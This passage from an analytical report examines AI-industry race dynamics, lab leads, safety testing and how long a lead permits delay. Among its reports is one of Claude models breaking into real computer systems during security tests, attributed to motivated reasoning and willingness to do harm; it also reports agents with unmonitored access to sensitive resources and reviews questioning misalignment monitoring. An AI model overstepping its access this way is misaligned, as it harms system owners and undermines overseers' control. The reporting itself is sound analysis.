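Gan divides the pressure on a company into parts and quantifies each. Three companies each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to capability research throughout a takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower company knows more about how to control AI at each level of capability when it reaches that level. A disaster at one company destroys the value of all three. If they survive, each has a business of some value, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. The earlier a company arrives, the more likely it is to win that prize.

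Gan defines the hurdle as the amount by which a month's delay must reduce the hazard before a company will accept the delay. Under a common rule that sets one research share for everyone, the hurdle is the discount rate, 0.25% a month, because later profits are worth less. A company choosing alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own work adds, so it needs three times the reduction, 0.75%. The additional 0.50% is the hazard externality.

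The contest for the prize adds far more. Gan sets its sensitivity at 7.5% a month, which means a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A company has two rivals to take the prize from, and the prize makes up half the industry's value, so the contest adds 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5% a month. The three parts add up to 8.25% a month, or 33 times the hurdle under the common rule.

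| | Hurdle per month | Share of computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, no hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest alone closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the hazard externality has already been removed, removing the contest closes only another 39% of the original gap. The two forces multiply each other because a company that ignores two thirds of the danger gives every private reason for speed three times the weight relative to the danger. Averaged over the two orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If the chance of disaster at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that average falls to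 44%, and the hazard externality accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

These sizes rest on assumptions rather than measurements. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the contest sensitivity that would make them do so. The contest's 7.5% is therefore the remainder that discounting and the hazard externality don't explain. If companies also hurry because they underestimate the danger or because their investors are impatient, the calculation counts that haste as an effect of the contest.

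In this model, delay helps only because safety knowledge accumulates. If it didn't, a slower takeoff would only expose everyone to danger for longer, and even the common rule wouldn't slow anyone down. Yet more safety work does not slow the race. If every company raises safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, research rises from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. Under the common rule, the same safety share would cut the risk to 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

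In Gan's calculations, the race speeds up as more companies join. Two companies devote 11% of their computing power to research and run a 53% risk, while four devote the maximum of 95% and run an 81% risk. Each new company brings its own computers, whereas Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, split a fixed pool of resources among more firms. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. Splitting the industry moves resources from safety to speed, so AI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

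Their model also has a critical market size, above which firms keep racing even though they expect the arrival of advanced AI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm outside the race would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. This is the same as Tan's reasoning, but here it applies only when there are enough competitors. The effect of giving each firm more resources also reverses at the critical size. When there are few firms, they can use more resources to improve safety as well as speed, so a limit on computing power could backfire.

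*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. The models agree that going from one company to two is dangerous. Whether going from three to five increases the danger depends on what the extra companies bring and how disaster happens, so a merger between two of five AI companies would not obviously make anyone safer.

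### When rivals slow down without a treaty

Gan concludes that a voluntary promise to slow down would not hold, because each company would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows how such a promise could hold. The papers disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about what companies can do after a breach. In Gan's model, each company chooses its research share once and can't respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's, each company can pace for as long as the other does and race forever after any departure. This threat is believable when racing is the best reply to racing. It then keeps both companies pacing, provided that each earns at least as much from permanent pacing as from permanent racing.

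That comparison counts only the companies' own profits. In the yearly example, a 3% annual chance of disaster is too low to sustain restraint, although hardly anyone outside the companies would accept it if the disaster meant human extinction. Companies that also care about what happens to everyone else would slow down at a lower chance of disaster. They also need to agree roughly on what that chance is. A company that believes it is 3% will race against one that believes it is 10%, and each will be acting sensibly by its own estimate.

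One company slowing down may not be enough to make the others follow. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors slow down when one firm credibly commits to doing so. In Gan's model, the others follow a small slowdown by one of N companies only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value of the business that each survivor keeps anyway. With two companies this is always true. With three the prize must be more than three times as large, and with four more than eight times. In Gan's three-company baseline, the others do respond to larger slowdowns. If one company cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

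Companies that would all prefer to slow down together may still fail to do so. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. If they meant it, they were describing a stag hunt, a game in which the obstacle to cooperation is each side's doubt that the other will cooperate.

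An agreed date for stopping makes that doubt easier to overcome. With the original figures from *Racing to Ruin* and news that takes two years on average to arrive, stopping together is worthwhile if each company thinks there is at least a 9% chance that the other is willing to stop. For a company to stop first, that chance must be at least about 17%. Both figures assume there are only two companies. If a third kept racing, it would push the frontier up by itself, and the other two would give up growth without removing the danger.

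## Does competition reduce care in practice?

The models so far assume that competitors work out which choice benefits them most and then make it. Real people may be more cautious or more reckless than this. To test the assumption, researchers have run a small simulated AI race, first with paid volunteers and then with language models. Public records also show how AI companies test their products, but seldom why a company acted as it did.

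### People in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, worth one step forward, and an unsafe move, worth 1.5 steps. An unsafe move also immediately earned more points, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds.

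Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the proportion of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With the 60% maximum, a winner who made unsafe moves in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of a setback.

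The table gives the average payoffs for a nine-round race, followed by what people actually did from the second round on.

| Maximum chance of setback | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe moves by real players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 points | 64% |
| 60% | 59 points | 27 points | 56% |
| 90% | 59 points | 7 points | 56% |

When the maximum chance of a setback is 10%, the players lose nothing by racing all-out, but at the two higher maximums both lose heavily. Even at 90%, a player whose rival is always safe does far better by making one unsafe move. A single unsafe move in nine rounds wins the race with a 10% chance of a setback, for an average of 99 points. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have the same incentive to be slightly less careful than the next team.

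The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at the 90% maximum than at 60%, and they weren't. Nor did players' choices in a gambling task beforehand predict how they would race. The 10% group was a later addition, and 69% of its members were South African, against 23% and 43% in the other two, so its higher rate may partly reflect who took part. (One of the paper's captions has that difference backwards.)

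The two findings most likely to be remembered from the experiment came from looking through the data afterwards. The first is that players tended to respond in kind. The odds that a player chose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. A player who chose unsafe half the time after a safe move would therefore choose it about 70% of the time after an unsafe one. The size of the effect depends on the method. In a fuller version of the analysis, the odds for a player whose own last move was safe are 1.8 times as high. In the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, they are only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance.

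The second finding, that players who are behind take more risk, has weaker evidence than the first, and the paper's title claims too much. Four versions of the main analysis include race position, and only one shows that being behind significantly increases risk-taking (p = 0.048). In that version, when both players had just moved safely, being a step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. For players who had just made an unsafe move, being further behind slightly lowered the odds of another.

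The two findings also overlap. Only unsafe moves can open a gap in this game, so a player is one step behind exactly when the rival has made two more unsafe moves. The rival's lead and the rival's carelessness are therefore nearly the same measure, the first taken over the whole race and the second over a single round.

Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that people would have taken more care alone. It also leaves out the shared hazard, since a setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge both limits. Each player was also one person with £2 at stake and two minutes to decide, while a company has lawyers, customers and staff who may object.

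Players tended to answer safe moves in kind as well as unsafe ones, so a safe move made the rival's next move more likely to be safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies continue to hold back because each expects the other to respond to a breach, and most of these players did seem to be watching each other.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., August 2026) compared seven language models with the people from that experiment. Each model played the two-player game against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

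Players with similar averages can behave quite differently. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but its rival's last move supplied only 7% of the weight in predicting its next one, against 48% for people and 51% for the much more careful Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe almost every time at the 10% maximum and almost never at 90%, following the payoffs in the table far more closely than people did. People were also more varied. A program that sorted the games by their sequence of moves found eleven common patterns, and people produced all of them, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fitted one of two.

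Instructions had a much larger effect than anything in the human data. Pham and colleagues told some models how much risk their company's executive liked to take. Going from the most cautious description to the most daring raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that hands research to AI agents might therefore be able to set their level of caution with a single sentence, and could lower it this way when in a hurry.

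Adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time with three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84% to 87% of the time. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these figures can't settle whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, which the formal models disagree about.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to one small, older model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17%. Its moves also depended on how the game was presented. When the letters P and Q replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe", the story around the game changed the model's choices only when P stood for safe. The newer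 models may have understood the game much better, but a model that avoids a move labelled "unsafe" may still be reacting to the label.

These results are not evidence about the companies that built the models. For example, Google's models were the most reckless players, but that does not show how carefully Google tests them.

### Less time for testing

The best-known claim that competition has made a company less careful concerns OpenAI. In April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside groups got for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with a later model, o3. Eight people familiar with the process described the tests as less thorough, and the newspaper linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead. OpenAI replied that it had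 made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

Both accounts could be true. An automated test can do overnight what used to take people weeks, and a company that releases models more often has fewer changes to check in each one. But automation mostly speeds up the search for problems that somebody has already thought of. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Testing for less than a week would probably have missed them. The newspaper's report is stronger evidence about the cause than any laboratory game because it comes from people who saw the change happen, though it is an anonymous account of one company.

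By 2026 some testers lacked tests hard enough to find the limits of new models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, to find the limit of the model's abilities quickly. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tried. METR couldn't establish a limit without writing harder tasks, so another month would have helped only if the testers had spent it writing them. METR still thought, based partly on information from Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

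The time between finishing a model and selling it may be the wrong measure of care. In a later progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) than assessments of a single model at its public release. By then, a company may have used the model internally for some time. If periodic assessments replaced some of the testing before release, a company could spend less time on that testing while taking more care overall.

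Companies have also published safety documents late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that it had tested the model's safety beforehand. If so, the delay kept information from outsiders but didn't make the model less safe. Competition may explain why Google released the model before publishing the card, but companies without rivals also publish documents late.

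Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment of its AI research to avoid helping rivals. This case is more clearly linked to competition, but the removals don't show that Anthropic did less safety work.

### What outsiders found at Anthropic

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks from its own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.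 Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested.

This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. Some of METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff, and Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. This is a good reason to be wary of METR's reassurances, but a weaker reason to doubt its criticisms, since a friendly reviewer would have had some motive to soften them.

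If the risk is low because a model's abilities are limited, a company can become more dangerous without becoming less careful. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" in its August report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). To stay at "low" with a more capable model, the company would need better safeguards than it had in July.

Anthropic and METR also disagreed about a warning sign. Anthropic sets thresholds to signal when AI has begun to speed up AI research dangerously. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A company with close rivals has a motive to interpret its own thresholds in its favor. But the review calls a crossing only plausible, and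 an honest reader could have reached either conclusion.

The August report also disclosed lapses. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic went eleven months without noticing that its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous content, had a gap in their coverage of chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists lapses including one in which AI agents had access to sensitive resources without restrictions or monitoring.

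In July Anthropic had also reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, after a mistake in an outside firm's test environment gave the models internet access. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

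These look like accidents, and competition may or may not have made them more likely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists accidents and corporate indifference separately from race dynamics as things that make AI more dangerous. Hurried people make more mistakes, but unhurried organisations also leave filters broken for months, and nothing in the accounts of these lapses ties them to a deadline or a rival's release. We know about most of them because Anthropic disclosed them, so a company that disclosed nothing could easily look more careful than it was.

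### When companies waited

Companies have sometimes delayed releases despite competition. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's first open-weight language model in years to allow more safety tests, noting that the company could not withdraw the weights once they were public. OpenAI released the model in early August.

In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a longer list of safety measures that had cost the company business, in a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin. The list included delaying the company's Mythos model and filtering requests about biology very strictly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply in full. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks that in several cases Anthropic had to act as it did for other legitimate reasons.

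Calvin's own list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the removal of an earlier promise to slow down or stop. Amodei defended the change to the promise as necessary flexibility and described the deals and research spending as ordinary business. They are ordinary, but they also make up most of what AI developers do when they race.

These delays show that competition hasn't eliminated care, but the race model doesn't predict that it would. When capabilities are public, the race model predicts that a leader will take about as much care as its lead allows, so delays should be most common where waiting loses little ground. OpenAI's delay of its open-weight model fits this prediction, since that model wasn't the company's most capable system. Anthropic's delay of Mythos may fit too, if the company was far enough ahead to wait without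 losing its lead. If a company in second place voluntarily held back its best model for a long time, that would be much harder to explain with the race model.

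## What a lead is and how large leads are today

Whether a company can wait without being overtaken depends on how far ahead it is. A lead in time is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capabilities. If Birch finishes a model in June that can do what Alder's model could do in February, Alder leads by four months.

Computing power, research staff and revenue are poor substitutes for this figure, because companies turn them into progress at very different rates. Meta has far more computers than the Chinese company Moonshot, yet in July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157 on the *Epoch Capabilities Index* and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 154. The index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. A lead in benchmark scores is a better substitute, but a three-point lead is hard to interpret without knowing how long the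 leaders took to gain those points.

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag in days, counting back from the day its weights became public to the first day a public closed model scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so by 3 December it was 93 days. A release-day figure therefore understates how far behind the follower will be over the next few months.

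The measure also responds slowly when the leader speeds up. Suppose Alder is four months ahead and starts working twice as fast, while Birch doesn't. For the next four months, Birch is still covering ground that Alder covered at the old speed, so the measured lead stays at four months. By then, though, Birch would need eight more months at its own speed to get to the point Alder has reached.

### The same months, a wider gap

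As the earlier example of Alder and Birch showed, the same lead in months can become a wider gap in capability when AI speeds up research. AI progress has already accelerated on several measures, so we can quantify this effect with real figures.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Recent pace | Four-month lead at earlier pace | Four-month lead at recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2 points | 4.7 points |
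| Log-perplexity of OpenAI's models | Falls 0.022 a year | Falls 0.156 a year | 0.007 | 0.052 |
| Length of task AI can complete | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 3.5 months | 1.5 times as long | 2.2 times as long |

In the first row, Epoch AI compares ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024. Log-perplexity, or loss, measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, date the change of pace to February 2026. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, so part of the acceleration may only reflect that newer models have trained on more code. The third row uses estimates from *METR Time Horizons* of how long a task can take a human before AI fails at it half the time.

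Task length is the easiest of the three to interpret. Mozilla used METR's data to estimate that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If a closed model can do half of the tasks that take a person twelve hours, an open one can do half of those that take about seven. A customer with two-hour jobs would hardly notice the difference, but a company trying to automate its research might care a great deal.

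### What the public record leaves out

Public scores leave out models that companies have built but not released. By December Anthropic had three unreleased models, one of them well above Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

The public record would still give the right lead in months if every company held its models back for the same length of time. But suppose Alder holds its models back for five months and Birch for one. If they release equally good models on the same day, they look level, although Alder is four months ahead.

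Tests also stop distinguishing between models once they get nearly everything right. In *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, the best models win over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. But at the hardest difficulty, two OpenAI models win 20% and 17% of games and the other models tested win almost none, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR has the same problem with tests relevant to AI research.

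Loss could help with both problems, because a company can measure it before release and it keeps falling after a model has mastered the usual tests. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki accepted that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Subtracting one company's curve from the other's can also give a lead only if both companies test their models on the same text.

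### Between the leading companies

In late October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index with 169 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. At 14 points a year, a three-point gap equals about two and a half months. Comparing release dates gives a shorter lag, because Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released six weeks earlier. Google was probably one to three months behind, and Anthropic and OpenAI were too close to separate.

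The uncertainty in the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 is as large as the gap between them. In mid-September, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Fable 5.1 164. Five weeks later, their scores were 169 and 166. Which model leads also depends on the subject. In September, GPT-6 Astra was ahead in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

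Google's record shows how much release decisions affect measured lags. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in early September, scored 157, a level that OpenAI had reached in March. The model belongs to Google's smaller and cheaper line and was probably never the best Google had. Measured by released models, though, Google then cut its lag from six months to six weeks in little more than a month.

Some American companies are further behind. In July, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 both scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

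### Between closed and open-weight models

Most estimates of this gap use Raschka's method of looking back in time, but with different tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies it to hacking and computer security. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports the latest results of its own security tests in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several more comparisons, including one on how well models understand photos of furniture assembly.

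| Test | Source and date (2026) | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General index | Raschka, December | 3 months |
| General index | Epoch AI, average from January to May | 4 months |
| Length of task | Mozilla, September | 4.4 months |
| Computer security | AISI, July, "broadly held" in December | 4–7 months |
| Computer security | Barry, October | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September | 7 months |

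Three to four months is a reasonable figure for general tests, but it may be too low for tasks that developers haven't prepared for. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. A company can train its models for a public test, deliberately or not. The analysis had only about 110 data points, so its estimate of the difference is rough.

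The choice of index can affect the measured gap even more than the choice of questions. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, 9.8 months behind, the widest gap it records. On Epoch's scores, a closed model had first passed V3's level only three and a half months earlier.

It isn't clear whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. Epoch's estimate rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, whereas AISI's fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 in July 2026. Mozilla calculates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but extending trends from a few recent models is risky.

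### Between the United States and China

The best closed models are American and the best open ones are Chinese, so people often treat the gap between closed and open models as the gap between the two countries. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* does this with Mozilla's comparison of open and closed models. This does little harm for now, but it would mislead if a Chinese company kept its best model private or an American company released its best one. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's figures.

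Epoch's scores imply that China was 4.4 months behind the United States in July 2026. The Chinese model Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, and the first American model to pass its score, GPT-5.4 Pro, had come out on 5 March. Epoch's 90% range for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The lag would be seven months if the true score were at the bottom of that range, and less than three if it were at the top. These figures ignore the uncertainty in the American scores.

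Later evidence suggests a similar lag. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro rose from two months in early November to three in early December. In AISI's tests, the same model did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at attacking three simulated computer networks. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag was four or five months. The best estimate for late 2026 is therefore a lead of three to five months, with longer leads in some specialised skills. This estimate covers only released models, and unreleased ones could make the true lead longer or shorter.

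### How followers catch up

A follower needs less computing power than the leader did to reach the same level of capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, estimates that the amount needed falls 16- to 60-fold a year. At that rate, a follower four months behind would need only 25–40% of what the leader used. The estimate depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, that used an unusually large amount of computing power for what they could do. At an older estimate of threefold a year, the follower would need 69%.

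Some of this saving comes from what others publish. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public data and methods of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better public data made training 12 times as efficient, and better public methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. A company that keeps its methods secret but publishes its data may therefore be giving away the more valuable of the two. However, the models in this study were tiny by current standards, and the relative gains could differ for frontier models.

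Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. Meta hired many researchers from its rivals in 2025. On Epoch's scores, Meta was 6.8 months behind the frontier with Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and 4.6 months behind with Muse Spark a year later. The hiring may have helped, but by July 2026 Meta was 6.9 months behind.

Followers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. This saves them from working out good answers, but they need access to the stronger model, so it works best against companies that sell their models widely. Stealing a model's weights shrinks the lead even more, to whatever the victim has achieved since finishing that model. The thief still doesn't know how to build the next model, so the lead can grow again. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists controls against this kind of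 theft among the protections for the company's more capable models.

### What keeps a leader ahead

Secrecy slows most of these forms of catching up, though it can't stop rivals from making the same discoveries themselves. More computing power lets a company run more experiments and gain more from some new methods, even when its rivals have read the same papers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In a very small training run, switching to the transformer from an older design gave the same benefit as having about 6 times as much computing power. In a run a hundred times larger, the benefit was equivalent to 28 times as much.

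But the largest training run doesn't necessarily produce the best model. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied 36 innovations used in two large models. The computing power needed to develop the most demanding ones doubled each year, but Barnett thought that limits on computing power alone were unlikely to slow such discoveries dramatically.

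AI that speeds up research could preserve a lead if the leader has better AI than its rivals. There are early signs of a speed-up. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed a very large piece of work on about 2% of working days in spring 2025 and about 8% a year later. However, Epoch also warns that even millions of AI researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results.

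### Chip rules

The United States tries to preserve its lead over China by restricting access to chips. Chinese companies had been able to use Nvidia's most advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month.

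The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Slower releases alone would lengthen the average lag, because a model falls another month behind each month until its successor arrives. The average lag is therefore the lag on release day plus half the time between releases. If every major model came out two months behind the frontier, the average lag would be five months with releases every six months and eight months with yearly releases. Smaller updates between major releases would reduce both averages, while a shortage of chips would probably put each new model further behind at release.

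Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete loss of access, but the rule requires licences instead of banning the business. The rule's effect will depend on how many licences the government grants and how much computing power Chinese companies can get at home.

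## What a lead can be used for

A few months' lead brings a company customers, prestige and easier recruiting. A lead also matters to people who worry about the dangers of AI, because a project that is well ahead can stop to make its system safe and still finish first, which a project with a rival right behind it can't do. This is the main argument that a careful project should try to lead, and it depends on four premises.

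1. Others will soon build very powerful AI, whatever this project does.
2. The project in front can afford a delay, or a safer system that performs less well.
3. This project would use its lead in that way.
4. Trying to get ahead doesn't add more danger than the lead removes.

Bostrom imagines a control method that needs six more months of design and testing after the rest of the AI works. If a team with close rivals paused for those six months, a less careful team might launch first, and the team that paused would perhaps lose any influence over what happened next. A team seven months ahead could finish the work and still launch first.

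The argument depends on how far behind the rivals are. If Alder is ten years ahead of Birch, Alder largely decides when powerful AI arrives and can't excuse itself by saying that others would build it anyway. If Alder is only a week ahead, it has no time to give up. The argument is most persuasive when the lead is between several months and perhaps a couple of years.

### How much time a lead buys

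Suppose Alder is L months ahead and slows to a fraction f of Birch's speed. Birch then gains 1 − f months' worth of progress on it every month and catches up after

L/(1 − f) months.

With a six-month lead, Alder can stop completely for six months or work at half speed for twelve. Both options delay it by six months, because twelve months at half speed produce as much progress as six months at full speed. Whatever speed Alder chooses, a lead of L months lets it delay by a total of L months before losing first place.

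Birch may also speed up by copying what Alder has already done. If Birch goes a quarter faster while Alder works at half speed, Birch closes the gap by 1.25 − 0.5 = 0.75 months of progress each month. It catches up after 6/0.75 = 8 months, and Alder's extra time falls from six months to four. If Alder stopped completely, it would have 6/1.25 = 4.8 months. To fit in six months of control work while stopped, it would need a lead of 7.5 months.

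Anthropic and OpenAI had no such lead over each other in October 2026, when their public models were too close to rank. Neither could have delayed at all without risking first place. Either could have stopped for three to five months before the best Chinese models caught up, provided that the Chinese companies didn't speed up.

Copying can also make a lead last longer, because a follower that depends on the leader slows down when the leader does. Suppose that three quarters of Birch's speed comes from copying Alder's discoveries as they happen. When Alder halves its speed, Birch's falls to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, and a six-month lead lasts 6/(0.625 − 0.5) = 48 months. (If Birch still has a backlog of Alder's older discoveries to copy, it won't slow down until it has used them up.)

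Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen make a similar point about China in a 2026 roadmap for AI companies, which another writer condensed in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*. If most Chinese progress comes from leaked models and methods, an early American slowdown gives up almost none of the American lead. So to know how long its lead will last, a company needs to know how much of its rival's progress comes from the rival's own research.

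Alder can also use its lead to build a safer but weaker system. With a six-month lead, its system is about 1.4 times as capable as Birch's if capability doubles every year, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every two months. Alder can give up that advantage without falling behind. Bostrom describes a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If speed counts fully as capability, a project building it would need a lead of more than 13 months, even at the faster rate. Bostrom adds that this handicap might last only until researchers find a control method that doesn't slow the system down.

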